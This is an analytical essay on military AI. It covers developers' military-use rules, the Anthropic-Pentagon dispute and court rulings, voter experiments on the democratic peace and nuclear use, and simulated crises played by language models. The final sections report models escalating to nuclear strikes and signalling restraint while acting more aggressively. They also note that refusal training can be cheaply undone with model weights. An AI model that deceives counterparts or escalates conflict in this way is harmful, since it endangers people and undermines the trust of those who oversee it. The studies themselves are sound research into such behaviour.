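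Days later, Google published a list of applications it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help to injure them, according to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*. Google accepted that it would lose some government contracts but planned to keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not say how anyone would hold the company to its principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

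The pledge did not cause Google to leave Maven, because Google had already decided to leave. Employee protest probably explains both the pledge and the departure. A better test of the pledge's effect came in October 2018, when Google stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications, so the pledge was not the only possible reason. Microsoft won the contract. The Pentagon later cancelled it, and in 2022 Google became one of four companies to share its replacement.

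Maven also continued without Google. Palantir's contract for it was worth roughly $1.3 billion by May 2025, according to Vision of Humanity.

Google removed its list of forbidden applications in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that global competition for leadership in AI had grown and that democracies should lead. No government had publicly demanded the change. Five months later Google received one of the Pentagon's four contracts with AI developers. Its employees had less influence by then, and in 2024 the company had fired about 50 of them after protests against a cloud contract with Israel.

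### Rules that gave way without a fight

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" applications from its usage policies, though it kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as building cybersecurity tools with a Pentagon research agency. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, an American weapons maker, on defences against drones. The opportunity to do defence work seems to have been enough to make OpenAI relax its rules, without any known threat against it.

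Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but this was hard to enforce because anyone could download the models. The rule therefore held back only users who respected the licence. In 2024, researchers linked to China's army described a military tool they had built on one of the models. Meta said it had not authorised this, but it could not take the model back. Within days of the news reports, Meta gave American national security agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

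The Chinese developer DeepSeek also loosened its restrictions on military use. The licence for its early models prohibited all military use, but it released its best-known model, R1, in January 2025 under a standard open licence with no such clause. Chinese military procurement notices have since mentioned DeepSeek's models. The company may not have arranged this, since an army can download the models like anyone else.

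As far as outside observers can tell, no Chinese developer has publicly refused to work with China's armed forces, though some may have objected privately. Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a company that resisted could not count on an independent court or a free press, so a private refusal might never become public.

### Anthropic keeps two limits

Anthropic's rules came under far more direct pressure from the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret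 clearance while these two limits were in force.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic it must allow "all lawful uses" before Claude could join the GenAI.mil portal. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract contain an "any lawful use" clause.

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because he thought current models were too unreliable to control them. He also thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to help the department improve them. This limit could therefore lapse as the technology improves, without any change in Anthropic's views. His objection to mass surveillance was about democratic values, so more reliable models would not remove it.

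Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and told him that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

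The Pentagon had other suppliers. xAI had already signed an agreement and Google was close to signing one, according to Common Dreams. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of the ban.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) cites press reports that the armed forces kept using Claude through Maven during the Iran war because it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove immediately. Neither of the developer's limits prohibited this use, because officers still approved the strikes. So the best-known developer norm on military AI allowed the developer's model to help one state attack another.

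### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. Lin noted that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, a senior official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

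In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion from defence work by two votes to one. The court applied a law that covers manipulation by "any person", which is broader than the California case's law on sabotage by "an adversary". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, even if the developer meant no harm. Judge Gregory Katsas, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, wrote that the Pentagon reasonably worried that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not safety restrictions that an American company had built in openly.

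The judges also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found that the company could not see the military's prompts, change a model it had delivered or shut it down, and that only the contract enforced the two limits. The majority in Washington stressed that, before delivery, Anthropic could train a model to refuse. Both descriptions can be correct. A contractual limit depends on the customer's honesty, while a trained refusal can work without it. If the Washington ruling stands, a developer that trains its model to refuse risks exclusion for doing so.

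Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company may decline military work, but that if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses, commanders can't be sure what their systems will do. The worry is reasonable for a model that might refuse an order in battle, and it explains why the Pentagon would choose another supplier. It doesn't explain why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to defence. Seventeen former national security officials warned that the ruling would discourage other developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

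On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

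Anthropic told the court that its refusal might cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the refusal the most consequential decision the company has made. Because it put so much revenue at risk, the refusal is much better evidence of commitment than a pledge that nobody has challenged. But Anthropic also had a model that the government badly wanted, and a developer with a weaker product might not have been able to afford to refuse.

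### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. However, the contract permits "all lawful purposes", and it bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The main Pentagon directive on such weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than banning them, so the contract might allow a weapon that met that standard.

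OpenAI argues that its technical controls make the limits more enforceable than Anthropic's. It provides the models only through the cloud, runs its own software to detect forbidden uses, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, which the contract does not provide. A drone that must keep working after it loses its radio link does need an onboard model, but a drone with a working connection could receive its targets from a model in a distant data centre. OpenAI's other controls would have to prevent that use.

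After criticism, OpenAI added a clause to its Pentagon contract on 2 March that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* had argued that the original protections were probably much weaker than OpenAI claimed. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof the limits would hold. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but only if OpenAI found out and was prepared to lose the business.

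### Who can change a developer's rules

Some developers have unusual structures meant to keep profit from overriding their mission. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that a single share, held through the seven co-founders' holding company, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

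This arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want to give up a principle for a large contract, but it does not commit the company to any particular principle. The founders and the trust's chosen directors could drop both military limits at any time. The trust's powers have no end date, but they can be amended. Google abandoned its weapons pledge even though its two founders still held about half of the votes at its parent company.

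OpenAI's 2018 charter bears more directly on racing. In it, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. If leading developers kept such promises, they would have less reason to cut corners on safety to win.

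OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was close enough and shared its values, the conditions for the help its charter promises. No outsider has an obvious legal right to enforce that promise, and the board could revise it. Since a reorganisation in 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the business, so it has the most influence over the charter's future. American law might also prevent OpenAI from helping a Chinese project, so the promise may be least useful between the United States and China, the two countries most likely to race.

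No internal structure can protect a developer from its own government. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic regardless of what its board thought. Abiri argues that the use of AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on the moral fortitude of one chief executive, and that only public institutions can settle the question. But in this dispute, an elected government was trying to remove Anthropic's limits. Public control would have led to more restraint only if Congress had passed a law or voters had wanted one.

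### Respect for sovereignty as a rule for models

Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications. Developers would train their models to follow that principle and to refuse, for example, to help plan the overthrow of a foreign government. The United States has already committed to the principle in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China.

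In its modest form, the proposal is a rule that officials could easily get around. Even this might show that the United States still valued sovereignty, and the signal would be stronger if removing the rule required a slow official procedure. A more ambitious version would have every American AI system always refuse, which would amount to a foreclosure guarantee.

The specifications that AI developers have published cover some of the worst things a government could do with AI, but not an ordinary attack by a lawful government on another country. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. OpenAI ruled out using its models for war crimes, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance in the late 2025 version of its Model Spec.

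Developers' rules may not apply to their military models. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and acknowledged that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Abiri reports that the company told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The version of Claude that matters most to a foreign government may therefore follow different instructions that outsiders have not read.

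A sovereignty rule would also be hard to write. A model would have to classify a country as attacking or defending itself, often from information supplied by one side. The developer would have to decide whether the rule treats Taiwan as part of China. The Shanghai Communiqué does not settle this, because in it the United States only acknowledged the Chinese position that the island is part of China.

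If Washington adopted the rule and Beijing wanted to check it, Chinese experts could test the public model. If the model refused all of 3,000 varied requests to help undermine another state, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would comply with fewer than about one in 1,000 such requests. Even at that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999 to the power of 1,000).

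The experts would also have to test the military version, which runs on classified networks, and confirm that nobody had altered it. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo training that makes it refuse requests. If Lin's findings are right, even Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks its models to do, and a rival government would be unlikely to get better access than the developer.

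The Washington ruling adds a legal difficulty. A developer that wrote a sovereignty rule into its military models without the Pentagon's consent would be training them to refuse tasks, which the majority treated as manipulation. Developers therefore could not impose the rule on an unwilling government, although the proposal is for the United States to restrain itself voluntarily.

### Did the rules restrain anyone?

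| Developer's rule | Main pressure on it | What happened to it | Who supplied the military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no weapons (2018) | Competition and demand for defence work | Removed in 2025 | Palantir on Maven, later Google too |
| OpenAI: no military use | Opportunities in defence | Removed in 2024 | OpenAI |
| Meta: no military use of Llama | Use by Chinese researchers, American demand | Exception for the US and its contractors in 2024 | Llama was already public |
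| Anthropic: limits on military use | Ultimatum and exclusion | Two limits kept, most others given up | OpenAI, xAI and Google |

Google, OpenAI and Meta relaxed their rules when military work became more attractive, which suggests that they kept the rules only while doing so required little sacrifice. Anthropic is an exception, since it kept two limits despite an explicit threat and a large loss of business. But it had already agreed to give up most of its other restrictions, and the two it kept were the ones it cared about most, so they are weak evidence of how firmly it would defend an ordinary rule.

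Four cases are too few to estimate how often such rules survive. The chance that exactly one rule in four survives serious pressure is 25 per cent if half of all such rules survive it, and 29 per cent if only one in ten does, so the record fits both rates about equally well. The cases also influenced each other, because each company knew what its competitors were willing to sell.

The known cases are also not a random sample, because disputes become public when a company protests, employees leak documents or somebody sues. A developer that quietly declined a contract or broke its own rule would be missing from the table.

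One company's rules on military use may not limit an army that can buy from another company. If four developers could each meet a military need, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the army would still have a 59 per cent chance of finding a supplier. Refusals could be more effective if the developers' decisions were linked, for example because their employees held the same views. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in support of Anthropic, but their companies continued to work with the Pentagon.

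A refusal can still matter if the other models are worse or if switching takes months. The Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to remove Claude. But it is unclear whether Anthropic's refusal prevented any use that its limits prohibited, because the public record does not establish that the Pentagon had planned to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Stronger evidence of restraint would be a government giving up a plan for a forbidden use after every capable developer refused, but no such case is publicly known.

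## What experiments on citizens and officials show

If voters keep democracies from fighting each other, they should be less willing to attack a democracy than an autocracy that is the same in every other way. No historical dataset contains such a pair, but researchers can invent one for a survey and randomly assign each person to read about one of the two countries. A large gap between the two groups' answers then almost certainly comes from what they read. However, the survey measures opinions, which leaders may ignore.

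### Would voters bomb a democracy?

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2013, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks surveyed 762 British and 1,273 American adults. They told participants that a country would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, that its motives were unclear and that it had refused all requests to stop. They randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, an ally and a major trading partner. Participants then said whether their armed forces should attack the country's nuclear sites.

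About 53 per cent of Americans supported attacking a non-democracy, and 42 per cent supported attacking a democracy. Allowing for the margin of error, this 11-point gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 17 points. In Britain, support was about 34 per cent for attacking a non-democracy and 21 per cent for attacking a democracy. Roughly 1,000 of the Americans later answered again about a country with the opposite regime type, and the gap was almost identical.

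Participants saw a democracy as less threatening and attacking it as more immoral. Tomz and Weeks attributed most of the effect to these two beliefs, and very little to the expected costs of a strike or its chance of success. This explanation is less certain because they randomised the country's regime type but not participants' beliefs about it. Someone who already opposed a strike may have called it immoral to justify their answer.

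The scenario closely resembles a preventive war because the target is about to become much stronger. Two in five Americans would still have attacked a democracy to stop that.

When researchers repeated the experiment in seven democracies in 2023, the average effect was about half the original size. The effect was clear in the United States, Brazil, Germany, Israel and Japan, and less clear in Nigeria. Indian participants did not distinguish between democracies and other countries, perhaps because Pakistan, India's main rival, has had elected governments for much of its history.

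### The Chinese public agrees

*Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Bell and Quek, 2018) gave people in China a translated version of the scenario. Support for a strike was 38.8 per cent if the target was not a democracy and 32.9 per cent if it was. This gap of about 6 points is half the gap in the original American experiment, and about as large as the effect of the target being China's ally. High levels of trade with China made almost no difference, which is evidence against any version of the capitalist peace that depends on public opinion.

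Chinese participants may not mean the same thing by "democracy" as Americans do. China's government calls its own system democratic, and participants who agreed might have been sparing a country they thought resembled their own. To test this, Bell and Quek looked at people with more exposure to the West, such as those who spoke a foreign language, and found similar or smaller effects. They concluded that different ideas of democracy did not explain the result. However, the gap was only about 1 point among people who had recently been abroad, so the question isn't fully settled.

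This result is a problem for theories that use voters' preferences to explain the democratic peace, which is supposed to hold only between democracies. If people in autocracies also prefer to spare democracies, and their rulers listen to them, then all states should attack democracies less often, but historically they have not. With the usual statistical method, Chiba and Gartzke's estimates implied that non-democracies started disputes with democracies more often than with each other.

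Defenders of the theory can answer that people everywhere might dislike attacking democracies, but only elections force leaders to take notice. That is coherent, but it shifts the explanation from citizens' preferences to their power, which none of these surveys tested.

*How ‘Democratic’ is the Democratic Peace?* reports an experiment in Brazil and China that varied whether the target country was a democracy and whether the United Nations had authorised force. Brazilians were less willing to attack a democracy, but Chinese participants made no clear distinction between democracies and other targets once the researchers accounted for UN approval. In both countries, UN approval had a larger effect than democracy did. This is unusually direct evidence that an international institution can change public support for using force. It offers little help between the United States and China, though,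 because each can veto a Security Council resolution authorising force against it.

The Chinese results may conflict because participants made assumptions about details the scenarios left out. Those who read nothing about the UN might have assumed that the UN would be less likely to approve an attack on a democracy.

### What else the word "democracy" suggests

An experiment isolates the effect of democracy only if both versions of the scenario leave readers with the same beliefs about everything else. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) examines this assumption. Chiba and Gartzke's use of birth rates required a similar one.

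Dafoe and colleagues gave the nuclear scenario to 3,080 Americans and asked them what the country had been like ten years earlier. People who read about a democracy were more likely to think that it was rich, Christian and mostly white, and that it was an American ally and trading partner. Telling participants that the scenario was not about a specific country did not reduce these differences. Specifying alliances and trade, as Tomz and Weeks had done, reduced the differences on those points but not the others. Such assumptions may also inflate results. An article in Political Violence at a Glance reports larger effects from short scenarios than from mock news stories, and attributes the gap to these assumptions.

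To reduce the problem, Dafoe and colleagues wrote a scenario about a fragile democracy whose president is shot by an army officer. In one version the bullet hits the president's shoulder and democracy survives, while in the other it hits the president's head and the army takes power. Readers had little reason to think the two countries had differed in wealth or religion before the shooting, and beliefs about most such matters became much more alike across the two versions. The effect of democracy on support for a strike did not shrink and, if anything, was slightly larger, so assumptions about wealth or alliances can't explain the whole effect. But the autocracy in this scenario is a military dictatorship that has just overthrown an elected government, and some readers may have been reacting to the coup.

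In *Separate but Unequal*, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024) argue that race explains much of the effect. In their view, Americans assume that democracies are white, and those who consider their own culture superior are more willing to attack countries they think are non-white. They told some of their 1,626 participants that the country was mostly white, others that it was mostly non-white, and gave the rest no racial information. Participants rated their support for a strike from 1 to 5.

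| Information about race | Effect of democracy on support |
|---|---|
| None | −0.31 |
| Mostly white | −0.31 |
| Mostly non-white | −0.19 |

The last figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect of democracy also came almost entirely from people who scored high on belief in their own culture's superiority. In a second survey, of 2,659 people, describing the country as non-white reduced democracy's effect by 45 per cent.

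Tomz and Weeks (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* and disagreed. They were defending their own earlier finding, but several of their objections are strong. The gap between −0.31 and −0.19 is well within the margin of error, even though only one of the two figures differs significantly from zero. Participants were not significantly more willing to attack non-white countries than white ones. If people assume that autocracies are non-white, telling them that both countries are white should have weakened the effect of democracy, but the effect stayed the same.

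In the survey by Dafoe and colleagues, 16 per cent of participants thought that a democracy was probably mostly white, compared with 6 per cent for a non-democracy. Even if believing a country to be mostly white cut support for attacking it by 30 percentage points, this 10-point difference in belief would lower support by only 0.10 × 30 = 3 points, far less than the original 11. The calculation is rough because people can also change how likely they think something is without crossing the line to "probably".

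Race therefore does not seem to explain most of the effect, though it might make the effect smaller for some countries. The 45 per cent reduction in the second survey narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, so Americans may show less restraint toward democracies such as India or Taiwan than the average result suggests.

### When the public accepts nuclear weapons

Other experiments test restraint in how a country fights. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans whether they preferred a nuclear or a conventional strike on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. People who opposed it seemed mainly to fear that other countries would later use nuclear weapons against the United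 States or its allies. This reasoning is closer to T. V. Paul's account of a tradition that leaders find useful than to Nina Tannenwald's account of a moral taboo.

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino went further in 2017 with a scenario modelled on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. In it, the United States could either invade Iran, at an expected loss of 20,000 American soldiers, or try to force a surrender by destroying an Iranian city with a nuclear weapon. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 per cent preferred it when it would kill 2 million.

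The targets in these scenarios could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nor could the targets in experiments in the United States and India described in Lawfare, in which 37 to 54 per cent of participants supported nuclear use by their own government or a partner country. The results suggest that moral restraint is weak when people do not fear retaliation. They are much weaker evidence about a war with China or Russia, which could respond to a nuclear strike by destroying American cities.

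Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such scenarios lack real political stakes. Participants also decide alone, without anyone arguing with them. Washington Monthly points out that the generals in Sagan and Valentino's scenario gave no opinion, whereas in a real crisis many experts and officials would probably speak out against using nuclear weapons. Public debate could strengthen restraint, but a president determined to use the weapons could also try to persuade the public.

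### Weapons that put no soldiers at risk

Many Americans accepted the deaths of foreign civilians to save American soldiers. Drones and autonomous weapons can also protect those soldiers, which might make it easier to start using force. In a series of experiments, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support drone strikes than operations with ground troops.

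The same feature may make a crisis easier to contain. Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games in which national security professionals had to respond after an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. They escalated less when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a crew. Suppose drones double the number of shootdowns from 10 to 20 a year, but halve the chance that each leads to a battle from 4 to 2 per cent. The expected number of battles would stay at 0.4 a year. Whether drones make war more likely depends on which effect is larger, and experiments that measure each effect separately can't establish that.

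Public opposition to autonomous weapons also depends on what rivals do. In a 2016 study, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop such weapons when they read that other countries were developing them. Voters who support a ban while it seems unnecessary might therefore abandon it during an arms race. Google similarly cited global competition when it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

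Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz reported experiments in 2025 on whether automation makes nuclear threats more persuasive. British members of parliament and two samples of the British public read about a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons. In some versions, Russia backed the threat with an automated launch system. Participants found the automated threat more credible and could become more willing to back down.

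Handing the decision to a machine ties a leader's hands. The leader can't easily back down, so the opponent has more reason to believe the threat. But a false alarm could then start a nuclear war. If the result holds for real governments, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping may have given up a way to make their threats more believable when they promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions.

But the participants learned from the scenario that the system existed. A real government would have to convince its opponent that the system worked and that nobody could switch it off. That would be about as hard to prove as a promise that no such system exists.

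### Do people overrule AI advice?

Agreements that require human control depend on people sometimes rejecting what an AI system recommends. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in 2024 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. People with very little experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with slightly more experience were the most likely to rely on it too heavily, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced.

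A short training course that gave officers confidence in AI but little understanding of its faults could therefore make them more likely to accept bad advice. The participants were ordinary citizens, however, without officers' professional training and legal responsibilities. Paul Lushenko's surveys of American officers suggest that they can support adopting AI-enabled weapons without trusting them. Distrust might lead an officer to check a recommendation carefully, but a survey can't show whether the officer would still do so with hundreds of targets to approve in a day.

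### From opinions to decisions

Politicians appear to take public opinion into account. Rathbun and colleagues cite two experiments that found this. In one, Tomz, Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force in a hypothetical crisis when they read that the public favoured it. This supports one step in the argument that voters restrain leaders, though these politicians were also making imaginary decisions.

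The size of the effect is harder to reconcile with the historical record. In the original experiment, Americans were about 1.3 times as likely to support attacking a non-democracy as a democracy. In Imai and Lo's data, under one definition of joint democracy, other pairs of states were 47 times as likely to go to war as pairs of democracies. The difference in opinion could still matter a great deal if leaders needed majority support, because just over half of Americans supported attacking a non-democracy and well under half supported attacking a democracy. But in Britain most people did not support the strike in either case, so a leader who needed a majority would not have attacked either country. Public opinion could contribute to the peace between democracies, but other causes probably explain much of it.

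The experiments more relevant to the United States and China concern how their citizens view a rival. Parallel surveys in both countries, summarised on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, found thinking consistent with the security dilemma, in which each side sees the other's efforts to protect itself as a threat. Asking people to consider the rival's point of view, a common remedy, could backfire when they felt that their country's identity or goals were under threat.

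*Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* found that Chinese participants were less supportive of invading Taiwan after learning about Western military measures against Russia. Learning about economic sanctions had only a marginal effect. Learning about the military measures did not noticeably reduce support for lesser military pressure on Taiwan, which could itself lead to a war.

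AI could also reduce voters' influence over whether a conflict begins, because autonomous systems might complete a first strike before voters could object. Leaders might still hold back if they expected voters to punish them at the next election, but voters can do that only if they find out what happened. They might never learn that their government had secretly sabotaged a rival's data centre, or that the rival's next attack was a response to it.

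## What happens when AI systems play the opposing sides

AI models can play both sides of a crisis for dozens of turns, whereas a survey participant makes one choice about an imaginary country that never responds. Researchers can also repeat the simulated crisis many times while changing a single rule, which they can't do with historical crises. The models' behaviour may matter in itself too, because armed forces already use AI to recommend targets and may come to use it for advice on whether to escalate.

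Changing the rules can greatly affect what AI agents achieve together. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had models act as four buyers and four sellers under five sets of trading rules, keeping their costs and valuations the same. The models achieved 88.6 per cent of the possible gains from trade when a central procedure matched their sealed offers, but 56.4 per cent when they bargained in random pairs. The effect also depended on the model. Google's Gemini achieved all the possible gains with central matching and 35.2 per cent in an auction where traders acted one at a time.

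Participants in that market could not attack each other. Studies of conflict between AI agents have varied deadlines, communication and written rules. None of the studies described here varied regime type on its own, so they cannot test the democratic peace.

### A game of attacking or waiting

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, studied a very simple game. In each period, two agents run by the same model chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The instructions ranked the outcomes for each agent, from best to worst:

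1. It attacks while the other does nothing.
2. Both do nothing.
3. Both attack.
4. It does nothing while the other attacks.

This is the same problem as in Fearon's deployment example when a state does best by being the only one to deploy offensively. In a single round, attacking is better whatever the other side does. Repetition gives the agents a reason to wait, because an attack also ends any chance of further peaceful periods.

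In the baseline version, the agents did not know how long the game would last. Chupilkin then added a third agent, or told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or let them post public messages that bound nobody. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for 320 games in total. Chupilkin's figures imply these shares of games ending in war:

| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
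|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The choice of model mattered more than most of the rules. GPT-5 went to war in almost every game and Claude Sonnet stayed at peace, whether or not they could send messages. The two models behaved alike only when the game had a known end.

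Game theorists explain the effect of a known end by backward induction. In the tenth period there is no future peace to protect, so both agents should attack. If both expect that, neither has a reason to wait in the ninth period, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Three-quarters of these games ended in the first period. People who play similar games in laboratories usually cooperate for a while and stop near the end, so the models followed the theory more closely than people do. Governments rarely know when their dealings with a rival will end. But a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead in AI might see few later chances for its restraint to be rewarded.

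Adding a third agent increases the risk of war even if no agent becomes more aggressive. GPT-5 Mini's baseline rate of 75 per cent is what two agents would produce if each independently attacked half the time (1 − 0.5²). Three such agents would go to war in 87.5 per cent of games (1 − 0.5³), but the actual figure was 95 per cent. The same calculation for all four models gives about 71 per cent, compared with 81.3 per cent in the experiment. So about a third of the increase comes from the extra agent alone, and much of the rest comes from Claude Sonnet, which never attacked when it had only one opponent.

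Allowing agents to send messages cut the share of games that ended in war by 22.5 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 11 to 34. Chupilkin attributes this to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing fits that explanation poorly. Agents could not read each other's messages until the second period, yet first-period wars fell from 51 without messaging to 33 with it. Each version had only one later war, so the whole reduction came before agents could read any messages. They may have expected a friendly message, or writing a promise may have made them more likely to keep it. A hotline between governments is supposed to work by carrying information, so this result is weak evidence about hotlines.

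In some games GPT-5 proposed a rule that agents announce attacks one period in advance. The rule would have removed the advantage of surprise, but nothing enforced it, and nine in ten of GPT-5's games with messages still ended in war.

The instructions also did not specify whether payoffs added up over time. An agent that counted only the final outcome had good reason to attack, while one that added up the peaceful periods had reason to wait. Claude Sonnet's explanations fit the second reading and described an attack as giving up a continuing stream of good outcomes. Some of the difference between the models may therefore have come from how they interpreted the rules rather than how aggressive they were.

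### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated a much richer crisis, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. These were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had a larger army and 347 warheads. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

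In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Once a crisis reached nuclear levels, a random accident could make a side's action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that side knew it was an accident.

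Payne measured deception by comparing signals with actions. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had signalled 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels, it went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. An opponent that had learned to trust Claude's signals at low levels would therefore have had trouble predicting its actions as the conflict escalated. Confidence-building measures between states have the same problem when they begin with promises that are easy to keep.

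No model chose any of the eight options for concession, withdrawal or surrender. The most conciliatory option they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their decisions.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. This figure may be too high, because it includes every action at or above a certain level of escalation, including threats to destroy cities. The opponent de-escalated in the next turn in only four of the 28 cases (14 per cent) where a model had taken such an action and the game continued. Elsewhere Payne gives 18 per cent for the same threshold. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 33 per cent.

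In these cases, nuclear strikes and extreme threats seldom made an opponent retreat, but the cases cannot show how often fear of retaliation prevented such actions.

All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme.

### Deadlines and scripted roles

Nine of Payne's games had no announced deadline, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. Its most extreme action in a typical open-ended game was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward, while in a typical game with a deadline it was to threaten the other side's cities. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its average action rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one. Claude's average rose only from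 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell slightly, so the deadlines mainly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

In one scenario, the two states competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover. It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. When the game had a known end, Chupilkin's agents mostly attacked immediately, whereas GPT-5.2 became dangerous as the end approached. A negotiator who sets a deadline to force an agreement could therefore provoke an attack either when the deadline is set or as it approaches.

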